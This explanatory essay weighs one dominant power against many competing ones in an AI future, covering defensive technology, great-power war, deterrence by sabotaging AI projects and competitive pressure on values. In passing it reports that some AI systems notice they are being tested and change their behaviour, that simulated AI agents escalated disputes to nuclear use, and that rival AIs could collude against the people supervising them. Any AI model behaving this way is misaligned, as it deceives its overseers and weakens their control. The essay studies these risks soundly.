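Buterin has since extended the programme. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports his proposal to weaken monopolies with products that connect to a dominant company's systems without its consent. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

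Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies first, but he doesn't think this is a complete solution, because for some dangers attack may keep its advantage over defence however far technology advances. He and Buterin disagree mainly about whether this is so, and the answer may differ from one danger to another.

### Would giving everyone powerful AI help?

The technologist Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" world, which relies on one extremely powerful and well-designed AI, with a "Plural" world, where almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He expects accidents and misuse in the Plural world, but says the printing press and the internet also brought both and still improved life overall. He puts the burden of proof on people who want a singleton, because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas fears of a runaway AI rest largely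 on thought experiments.

An actor's share of power is a poor measure of the harm it can do. Five people with a lethal virus could kill billions, even with almost no share of the world's wealth or armed force. This is a problem for the similar argument that no small group can dominate or destroy the rest if nobody holds much power. A reader of Naam's essay made the same objection by asking him to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Broad access protects people only where defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers do.

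#### Computer security

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own software for flaws before releasing it, and they can copy one repair to millions of machines within hours. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, more investment also seems to favour defence eventually.

The benefits have been slow to appear. The security firm zkSecurity says AI-assisted bug finding and attack development became practical towards the end of 2025. On its blog, the firm gives the opinion that total losses have not fallen and that attacks on smaller projects have increased sharply. Programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws now receive valuable findings mixed with duplicates and worthless AI-written reports. This is weak evidence about the overall balance, since losses could stay level while defences improve if attacks also increase. But it makes sense that small projects would suffer first, because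 they may have nobody to install a repair, while their attackers can use the same tools as everyone else.

Formal verification could change the balance more fundamentally. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testing usually covers only some inputs. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, an operating system core with under 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make such proofs common. An AI can invent a false step without doing harm, because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects bad ones.

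People still have to specify the right properties to verify. A payment program could be proven never to create money out of nothing and still send it to the wrong person. Inabinet (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* that Buterin also expects AI-assisted verification to become one of the most important tools in computer security. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes his plan to verify the most critical parts of a system and sandbox the rest, so that a flaw in a less important part does only local damage. The case for broad access is therefore plausible in the long run, though attackers may do well until defenders have replaced much of their old software.

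#### Engineered pandemics

People are much harder to repair than software. A virus copies itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but testing and production took most of the year, so Britain didn't begin mass vaccination until December. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little of that time, but an AI that helped an attacker design a virus might remove the main obstacle to an attack.

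Many companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests, a defence that works before an outbreak. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that this software often missed them. The researchers helped fix the software before publishing, and gave the most sensitive details only to approved applicants. Even after the fix, about 3 per cent of the variants most likely to work got through. Early access let experts strengthen the defence, but giving everyone the details at the same time would have helped attackers too.

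It would make sense, then, to widely share AI tools for securing software and restrict those most useful for designing pathogens. But one general-purpose model may be able to do both, and freely downloadable models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only months, so restrictions may not last long. Filtering indoor air is a more robust defence because it works against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet, but fitting filters in the world's buildings would take years.

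DNA suppliers can also stop an attack. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a machine. If a hundred suppliers each independently missed 3 per cent of dangerous orders, an attacker who tried them all would have about a 95 per cent chance of success. If they all used identical screening software, an order refused by one would be refused by all, and the attacker's chance would stay at 3 per cent. Separate suppliers could also protect themselves by sharing their refusals, since an attacker would usually be refused many times before one accepted the order.

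## Would several great powers keep the peace?

A DNA supplier can refuse an order from a lone attacker, but it can't stop a great power that makes its own weapons. The most destructive wars of the last century were fought between great powers, so the safety of a multipolar world depends heavily on how often its strongest members fight. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether a world with two great powers is more peaceful than a world with several. Since the end of the Cold War, they have also argued about how peaceful a world with a single superpower is.

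### Several powers, two or one

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of great powers rises above two. *N* powers form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. With more pairs, a government's opponent over trade may be its ally over a border, and the same two camps are less likely to face each other in every quarrel. A government with many rivals also has less attention for each, which makes it harder for any two powers to drive each other into an arms race.

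Waltz thought several great powers were more dangerous than two, because each government has to estimate the strength of every rival and guess which of them would fight together. Two superpowers have only each other to study. They can also restrain their allies, because they can manage without them, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) describes how Germany, by contrast, felt surrounded by enemies in 1914 and feared losing Austria-Hungary, its only European ally. Germany therefore gave Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia, and a local dispute grew into a world war.

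More powers also mean more pairs that could fight. The table shows how the total risk of war would grow under three assumptions about attention, with the risk between two powers set at 1.

| Great powers | Pairs | Attention for each rival | Total risk if attention has no effect | Total risk if each pair's risk depends on one side's attention | Total risk if it depends on both sides' attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
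| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 28 | 4 | 0.57 |

Suppose there are five powers, and each divides its attention equally among its four rivals. If this cuts each pair's risk of war to a quarter of what it would be in a two-power world, the ten pairs together still carry 2.5 times the two-power risk. If the risk depends on both sides' attention, each pair's risk falls to a sixteenth and the total falls to five-eighths. Divided attention therefore makes the world safer only if war requires concentrated hostility on both sides. That fits arms races fairly well, but a surprise attack is easier when the victim is focused on another rival.

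Deutsch and Singer did not expect a multipolar system to last forever. They cite the historian Arnold Toynbee's count of Italian city states, which fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527. If stronger states absorb weaker ones faster than new states appear, only a few powers eventually remain.

The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with a single superpower is even more peaceful. The United States was so far ahead after the Cold War that no other state could hope to replace it, which removed the rivalry for first place that had caused many earlier wars. Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States had been at war in 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. A weak state that fears the superpower has no other great power to protect it, so it may seek nuclear weapons, and the superpower may attack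 to stop it.

Wohlforth and Monteiro mostly describe different kinds of war, and neither describes a singleton. A world with one superpower could have many small wars and no great-power war, which would be terrible for the weak states involved but much safer for civilisation as a whole.

### What the war statistics can tell us

Wayman tried to reconcile Waltz with Deutsch and Singer by separating two meanings of "bipolar". Power can be concentrated in two states, or alliances can divide the great powers into two camps, and one can happen without the other. The Second World War had two camps but several strong powers. By the early 1970s the two superpowers remained, but the camps around them had loosened. Wayman expected concentrated power to keep wars small and rigid camps to make wars more likely.

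He tested this on the great powers from 1815 to 1965, which numbered between four and eight at any time. He measured the distribution of power and alliances at roughly five-year intervals and compared each measurement with the wars of the next five years. He counted power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the great powers' combined capabilities. By that measure, power was multipolar 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the wars began in those years, so wars were no more frequent than in bipolar years. But three quarters of the wars in multipolar years were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of those in bipolar years were small.

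When alliances shifted away from two camps, less war tended to follow in the twentieth century (a correlation of −0.48), as Wayman had predicted, but more war tended to follow in the nineteenth (0.31). He suggests that growing hostility may have both led to war in the nineteenth century and prompted states to leave their alliances to keep their options open, but he had no data on hostility to test this.

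Other researchers reached different conclusions. Haas (1970) found that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars", almost the reverse of Wayman's result, though Wayman suspects that Haas classified historical periods by impression. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted the pairs of blocs among all states, not just the great powers, and found that more pairs were associated with more war in the twentieth century (a correlation of 0.32). His method is sensitive to trivial changes. For 1960, it counted Finland and Mongolia as a bloc, which raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have.

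These studies can't settle the dispute, because there is too little history to study. Wayman had about 30 measurements, and consecutive ones often describe the same alliances and rivalries. The two world wars dominate any measure of how large wars were. There has also been only one long contest between two superpowers, and both had nuclear weapons for most of it, so we can't tell whether the peace held because there were two superpowers or because they had nuclear weapons.

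Even the Cold War's long peace is weaker evidence than it seems. Two world wars broke out in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. If such wars arrived at random at that rate, the chance of going 45 years without one would be about one half.

### Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

Fearon's two obstacles to a peaceful deal, hidden strength and unreliable promises, can affect any two states, however many others there are.

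Suppose States A and B dispute an oilfield that will yield 100 this year and 100 next year before it runs dry. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. The winner would take all the oil, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to B. Any deal that gives A between 110 and 130 of the 200 is better for both than fighting.

They may miss that deal because of private information. If A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent, war is worth 150 to A, but B doesn't know this and will concede no more than 130. A could announce that it has the weapon, but a state without one could make the same announcement. Proving that the weapon exists might show B how to defeat it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of the United States, which would struggle to prove that its nuclear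 forces could survive a first strike, because the proof could make them easier to destroy.

Even with no secrets, the states may fight because they can't make binding promises. Suppose B is growing stronger, so A's chance of winning will be lower next year. Next year, B can offer A as little as A would then expect to get from fighting. A will keep the peace only if this year's share and next year's minimum add up to at least 110, the value to A of fighting now.

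| A's chance of winning next year | What A can count on next year | What A needs this year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 60 | Peace |
| 40% | 30 | 80 | Peace |
| 20% | 10 | 100 | Peace only if A gets all of this year's oil |
| 10% | 0 | 110 | War |

In the last row, A attacks because this year's oil can't make up for what it will lose. B would promise A another 10 next year, since it would still end up with 90 instead of the 70 it expects from war. But B will then be strong enough to break the promise, and no court can enforce it. A deal is possible when the decline is slow but may not be when it is fast, even if neither state is unusually aggressive.

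Concessions can fail for the same reason, whether between countries or between AGIs. In Assadi's example, a country that receives 60 per cent of the disputed resources becomes stronger and can come back with new demands.

The damage a war would do matters as much as the speed of the shift. If each side lost 100 by fighting instead of 10, war now would be worth only 20 to A. B could give A 20 from this year's oil, and A would accept even if it expected to be helpless next year. Nuclear weapons may keep the peace between rising and declining powers in this way, as long as neither side finds a way to escape retaliation.

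### Would states go to war over AI?

Advanced AI could worsen both of Fearon's problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a government can count planes and missiles, but not an AI's abilities. Existing AI tests are often unreliable, so rivals looking at the same system may disagree about who is ahead. A state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already broken into its computers. Both sides could then go to war, each believing it would probably win.

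If AI began to improve itself rapidly, power could shift within months instead of decades, as in the last row of the table. AI might also make war less damaging for the leading power. Some analysts fear that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. Fearon doubts this and expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But a government would be quicker to attack in a crisis if it even suspected that its deterrent was about to fail.

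Rendall and colleagues don't think preventive war is the obvious result. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. It's hard to imagine either bombing the other's datacentres to stop something that looks like ordinary computing. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

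Fear that a rival is racing could also start a race. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and the United States has loosened some of its export controls on advanced chips. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, argues that American actors have largely created the narrative of a race for lasting dominance. China might still start racing if it believed the United States was doing so. The situation would then resemble a stag hunt in which each hunter settles for hare because he expects the other to.

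### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals can prevent such a shift without going to war. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain control of the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

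A rival can choose among several levels of force:

- Espionage, such as breaking into developers' phones and messages.
- Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks on datacentres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
- Physical attacks on the same targets.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

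In the oilfield example, State A would no longer have to choose between war and decline. It could stop B from growing stronger while losing much less than 10, and B would know this before it invested.

The proposal depends on rivals staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained exposed to retaliation. They want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify giant datacentres. They estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They also recommend building datacentres far from cities and agreeing in advance on what each level of force means.

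A saboteur first has to find the right project. Satellites can spot a large datacentre but can't show whether its chips are serving customers or designing a more powerful AI. Better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, as Rendall and colleagues expect, leaving no giant datacentre to find. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on today. Later, they suggest, AI inspectors could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it keeps to agreed limits. That would help a great deal, but only if states let the inspectors in.

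It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. AI improves in many small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation by itself, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Agreed limits would help, but governments would have to keep revising them as the technology changed. False alarms are another risk, because any rival can act alone. If five rivals each had an independent 5 per cent chance of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 23 per cent. MAIM may therefore work better between two powers than among many.

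Sabotage might also escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, MAIM would depend on threats to use missiles and be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and want states to develop better cyberattacks to avoid them. But they also want developers to protect their models from terrorists, and the same precautions would make sabotage harder for states. The two aims are compatible only while state hackers remain much better than everyone else.

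Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still prefer deterrence to a race. They expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not stop it permanently, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the standoff shouldn't last for decades. Deterrence would mainly be useful for giving rivals time to agree on inspections, and it would be a poor substitute for those inspections.

### Conflict and collusion among AI agents

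States and companies may also let AI agents (systems that act on their own for long periods) deal with one another directly. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong even if each agent would be safe in isolation.

Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it together. In one experiment, language models trained on different countries' driving customs often failed to clear the way for an emergency vehicle. This is another example of the driving game, and the same failure could happen on a larger scale wherever agents from different communities meet without a shared rule.

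Conflict happens when agents have different goals and fail to compromise. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated some disputes unpredictably, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are obsolete and the war game was simple, so this is weak evidence about today's systems. The speed of AI agents is a more lasting concern, because two of them could escalate a dispute before anyone had time to intervene.

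Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders. Economists studied German petrol stations that had apparently begun to use pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both had adopted the software, but not if only one had. Nobody needed to tell the algorithms to fix prices. Collusion is also a danger for any plan to have rival AIs keep each other in check. If the AIs gained more by working together against the people supervising them, those people would in effect face one power instead of several.

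### Could AI make promises that states can't?

AI might also help with the problems Fearon identified. Cryptographic proofs could let a state show that it has enough missiles to retaliate without revealing where they are. Better lie detectors, if anyone can build them, could show whether a leader intends to fight. Assadi considers both possibilities but warns that technology may make deception easier as much as it helps states prove they are honest.

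A deposit can make a promise more credible. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit a large sum, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. In the last row of the oilfield table, State B could prevent the war by depositing slightly more than 10 with someone who would pay A if B refused to share next year. But by then B might be strong enough to seize the deposit. A state with superintelligence might be able to take back almost any deposit.

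Some writers expect AIs to trust each other by reading each other's code. An AI could verify that a rival would keep its promises, and could change its own code to make itself do the same. This would work for a short program with clear rules. Modern AI systems are huge collections of numbers produced by training, and Assadi doubts that such systems could read or rewrite one another reliably. Watching how they behave isn't enough either. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

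Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement on their own. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the design. A 2015 programming competition showed how hard that is by asking contestants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked legitimate but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program changed how much of the data it examined, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake weapons while keeping real ones. Lennart Heim, a researcher whom Assadi cites, points out that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows formal verification. Even then, the two sides could misunderstand what they had proved.

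A treaty bot able to stop any signatory from cheating might also be able to stop that signatory from doing anything else, which could end the multipolar world the bot was meant to protect. Assadi admits that the line between close coordination and a world government is blurred, and isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under its first constitution, from 1781 to 1789.

Whether a treaty's enforcer is itself a dominant actor depends largely on what it can do and who can remove it. Someone who can only release a deposit doesn't rule anybody. The joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for AI projects wouldn't create a ruler either, if they can only shut a project down and the states can agree to dismantle them. An enforcer that could defeat all the signatories together would be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, even if it used its power only to uphold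 one treaty.

It may be hard to keep an enforcer weaker than that. The enforcer would have to improve as fast as the signatories' best AI, or the leading state could wait until it was strong enough to break the treaty. The signatories would therefore have to keep making the enforcer more powerful while still being able to check that it served all of them.

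## Would competition wear away what each community values?

Powers that never fight one another still compete for wealth, people and territory. A community that spends heavily on things that bring it no advantage may slowly fall behind one that doesn't. Peaceful competition could therefore remove the differences that make a world of many communities attractive. Assadi calls a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen an "evolutionary future".

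### What if the things people value don't pay?

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that if competition is heading that way, only a singleton can stop it. His argument has five steps:

1. Some traits that people value may make their owners worse at gaining resources and reproducing.
2. Under free competition, agents without those traits gain on agents that have them.
3. Nobody can reliably stop such agents from appearing, so the valued traits will last only if society's rules make them pay.
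4. A power that imposes such rules on its own territory produces less than rivals that don't, so it loses ground to them.
5. A singleton has no rivals, so it alone can keep the rules in force.

Two scenarios illustrate the first step. In one, people scan their brains and run the copies, or uploads, on computers. An upload can save effort by hiring specialised modules to do its arithmetic, choose its words and make its decisions. Uploads that do these things themselves lose business to cheaper competitors. Eventually the economy might be rich and ingenious but consist entirely of modules that aren't conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy it. In the other, minds stay conscious but work at dull tasks without a break, because those that stop for music, friendship or games earn less.

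Bostrom does not claim that either scenario is likely. Minds like ours might turn out to be efficient, for example if modules work well together only when they have developed together. Music and humour might survive as ways to show off ability, as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy. But he expects advanced minds to find ways to prove ability that take less effort, just as banks already check a borrower's accounts rather than judging his wealth by his watch.

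The comfort of modern life is weak evidence against these scenarios. Incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, which was possible because many people want few children and each child takes years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves immediately. If their number doubled every month, there would be 4,096 times as many after a year, and average income would collapse until most could barely pay for the computers they ran on. They would then have little to spare for anything that didn't help them compete.

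A community can be outcompeted in the mild sense that its share of total wealth shrinks, or in the harsher sense that it dies out. Suppose two communities start out equally rich, but one spends so much on festivals that it grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 3. After 500 years the festive community is about 20,000 times richer than it was, but it has less than 1 per cent of their combined wealth. It would be outcompeted in the harsher sense if its far richer neighbour then took its land and it died out. Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because the faster growers use up space and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. A community that only wants to be left alone might find it quite acceptable.

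### Taxing what wins

Careful copying could prevent random errors from producing uploads that care only about multiplying. But uploads would also change as they learned, grew and combined modules in new ways. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to have more copies of themselves. Bostrom thinks preventing all such changes might require a society in which nobody could experiment, which would be undesirable in itself.

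He thinks a ban on outsourcing would be expensive, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that keep the valued traits. Suppose an upload that outsources everything earns 120 a year, one that keeps its human traits earns 100, and there are equal numbers of each. A tax of 10 on each upload of the first kind would fund a subsidy of 10 for each of the second. Both kinds would end up with 110, so neither would have more to spend on copying itself.

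The people who care about these traits could pay the subsidy themselves, but Bostrom doubts this would be enough. Richer competitors might rob them or bend the law, and the values of those paying might drift over the generations. Many people might also want such minds to survive but hope that somebody else would pay.

The society with the tax earns an average of 110 per member. A neighbouring society made up entirely of outsourcers earns 120 per member and can invest the difference. The tax has stopped selection between individuals but not between societies, so the taxed society falls behind. Its leaders might foresee this and abolish the subsidy long before it happens.

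This fourth step is the weakest, because being richer does not always let one society displace another. Bostrom doubts that the less efficient minds would die out even in a war over resources. Alliances might include both kinds of minds, and if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some of the less efficient ones would be safe on the winning side. But he argues that the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, so his conclusion does not require a world government. He concedes that a singleton might make oppression global and permanent.

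### Who reaches the frontier?

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) works out how competition would affect settlers spreading between the stars. In his model, small craft called seeds land at "oases", such as stars, and build colonies that launch more seeds. The settlers have varied aims and act independently. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it.

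Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey on average. If *N* is greater than *A* at the frontier, the settlers there are multiplying. Some of them could leave a little sooner with fewer seeds and still keep up their numbers, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until *N* = *A*, when on average only one seed from each frontier colony founds another colony. If *x* is the length of each journey and *T* the time from one landing to the next, the frontier moves at the highest speed *x*/*T* for which *N*/*A* is at least 1.

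Suppose, with invented numbers, that one seed in 1,000 survives a 20-year journey of ten light-years. A new colony starts with enough resources to launch one seed, and its resources double every decade, so after a century it can launch 1,024. A colony that spends half its resources on a pleasant life needs one more decade to launch as many.

| | Everything goes on seeds | Half goes on seeds |
|---|---|---|
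| Years at each oasis | 100 | 110 |
| Years from one landing to the next | 120 | 130 |
| Distance covered in a million years | 83,000 light-years | 77,000 light-years |

The pleasant life delays settlers by only ten years at each stop, but after a million years they are 6,000 light-years behind, and others have already claimed the oases ahead. Frontier settlers would also devote a lot of resources to making their seeds sturdier. If one in a trillion ordinary seeds survives, then one in a million survives when the danger at every point is halved, so each sturdier seed is worth a million ordinary ones.

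This pressure is strongest at the frontier. Hanson finds that behind the frontier, each generation stays longer at its oasis and values being near the front less. The model assumes that the race has gone on long enough for selection to decide who leads it, and that nobody has agreed to slow down. Hanson (2008) says that the mix of settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That era might have to come before the first launch, since nobody could easily catch a fast seed afterwards. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone settlement until it knew how to give all its colonists a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on.

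### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical example. Farming feeds more people than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers too. Early farmers were worse fed and more often ill, so most people would probably not have chosen this change, but nobody could choose for everyone. Farming later supported cities and modern medicine, so an evolutionary future is not necessarily bad, even though nobody chooses it.

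Competition seems to constrain societies less today than it once did. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although Assadi thinks that relaxing the rules would make these countries healthier and more competitive. He suspects that this freedom is temporary. Rising incomes let people afford costly choices, but growth may eventually stop. Technology also changes so fast that the most competitive way of using one generation doesn't have time to spread everywhere before the next arrives.

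He identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that few people want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same among independent powers, as when countries agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.
- A strong defensive advantage could let a community ignore its competitors, because they couldn't take what it had.

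If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi gives no figures of his own. The table shows the result for three imaginary people.

| | No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defensive advantage, given both | Minimum chance of an evolutionary future |
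|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided about all three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Doubtful about all three | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 45% |
| Confident in defence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3% |

These are minimums because a world government could exist and still fail to restrain competition. The result falls below 1 per cent only if a person is almost certain of one condition or gives each of them roughly a four in five chance. The figures also assume that civilisation survives, so a 20 per cent chance of extinction would reduce the first person's 12.5 per cent to 10 per cent.

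The calculation assumes that competition wins whenever all three conditions fail, but it might not. If it won only half the time, the result would be half as large. The conditions also have to last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have lasted for only about a thousandth of the time the Earth is likely to remain habitable.

Coordination would be easier if people came to want the same things. Assadi considers several ways this might happen, such as better evidence settling political arguments or long reflection leading people to similar moral views. But if their values converged, there would be fewer differences left to protect.

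### Islands in the sea and in space

Of the three conditions, only a strong defence lets communities stay different without a common government or agreement. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a possible example. Farmers had displaced hunter-gatherers across much of the mainland, but couldn't compete for islands their boats couldn't reach.

The sea protected the Andaman Islanders until ships improved. Britain founded a penal colony on the islands in 1858, and disease and violence reduced one group, the Great Andamanese, from several thousand people to about fifty today. The people of nearby North Sentinel Island still hunt and gather, largely because India, a far stronger state, leaves them alone and forbids anyone to land.

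Distance might provide a more lasting defence. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that they can no longer affect each other. Better ships could not overcome this separation, but it will come long after any race to settle the nearer galaxies. Until then, communities around different stars could still attack each other, though an attacker would have to bring everything across interstellar space while the defender could use a whole star's resources.

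Whether that would be enough is disputed. In Nautilus, the philosopher Phil Torres takes up Deudney's warning and argues that space colonies could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls his picture of a war of all against all largely flawed. Much depends on weapons that nobody has built. A missile travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take 10.1 years to cross ten light-years, and its target would see the launch only about five weeks before it arrived. Distance would protect people much less from such a missile than from an invading army.

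### Compete now, enjoy it later

A community may not need a strong defence from the start. It could compete as hard as its rivals until it was safe, and only then live as it wished. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, two researchers who study the long-term effects of AI. In the colonisation race, settlers who wanted a pleasant life would put everything into seeds until no empty oases were left. The seeds would need instructions for what to do afterwards, but these would take up a tiny part of their memory. Even if the instructions slowed a seed by one part in a billion, it would be only ten light-years behind after travelling ten billion light-years.

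The same reasoning applies to economic growth. Suppose a community with costly values starts out as rich as a rival that grows by 3 per cent a year. The table gives the community's share of their combined wealth.

| The community's yearly growth | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (it enjoys its values now) | 27% | 0.006% | practically zero |
| 2.9% (it postpones most of them) | 48% | 27% | 0.006% |
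| 2.999% (it postpones nearly all) | 49.98% | 49.8% | 48% |

The damage depends on how much growth a community gives up each year, multiplied by how long the competition lasts. Giving up a tenth of a percentage point for a thousand years does as much harm as giving up a full point for a hundred. No real economy could grow at 3 per cent for 10,000 years, but a small difference in growth would have a similar effect at lower rates. In space, the competition has a natural end, because the expansion of the universe puts the most distant galaxies out of reach.

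This strategy requires people to give up much of what they value for the sake of distant descendants, who may no longer want it. A community that has lived exactly like its rivals for a thousand years may have come to share their values. To prevent this, Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which an upload authorises a trusted friend, or an earlier copy of itself, to undo any change that the upload would not have approved beforehand. That might preserve an individual's values, but would be harder to use for a whole society that kept learning and changing.

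In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether patience would be enough. He distinguishes the people or machines that do the work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard for their children don't do the guarding, but their values still determine whom the guard protects. Similarly, AIs could do all the work once humans could no longer compete as workers, and human values could still direct it.

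Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. The first is like an arms race, where every side would be better off with fewer weapons and so has a reason to negotiate. The second, harder problem arises when holding certain values gives a competitive advantage. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is roughly that this doesn't happen, because people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and differ only in how they use what they gain.

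The assumption could fail against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A patient community would copy them if burning one galaxy won it two more, but not if it gained less than it destroyed. The locusts would burn the galaxy either way, which might give them a lead. They would also have little reason to agree to save resources, since they want to burn them. Good values could also be a handicap if they required time for reflection or ruled out certain tactics.

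Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on locust-like competitors, even though giving anyone the power to impose them is dangerous. A less worried reader put the chance that defence will be easier than attack in space at about 80 per cent, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. These are guesses, but they show how much the case for a central authority depends on whether communities can defend what they hold.

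### Losing control without a culprit

Competition could also take the future out of human hands even if nobody wanted that result. In a 2021 essay on "multipolar failure", the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which companies first use AI to advise their managers and later to replace them. The most automated companies work faster, win more contracts and increasingly trade with one another, until they no longer need people as workers or customers. They keep expanding and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need to live. No single company causes this, because if one held back, a competitor would take its place.

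*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to culture and government. Companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives both a reason to treat people reasonably well. If AI replaced these people, that reason would weaken. People would lose their wages and their say in economic decisions, AI-made content would increasingly shape what they believed, and a state run efficiently by AI would have less need to listen to them. Each loss would make the others harder to resist, because people with less money also have less political influence. People's loss of influence could be permanent even if no AI ever seized power.

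Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes many ways for one loss to cause another, but hardly any for a loss to provoke people to resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. People might even act before powerful AI exists, because they expect it. Jedlička calls this kind of social upheaval a "social singularity".

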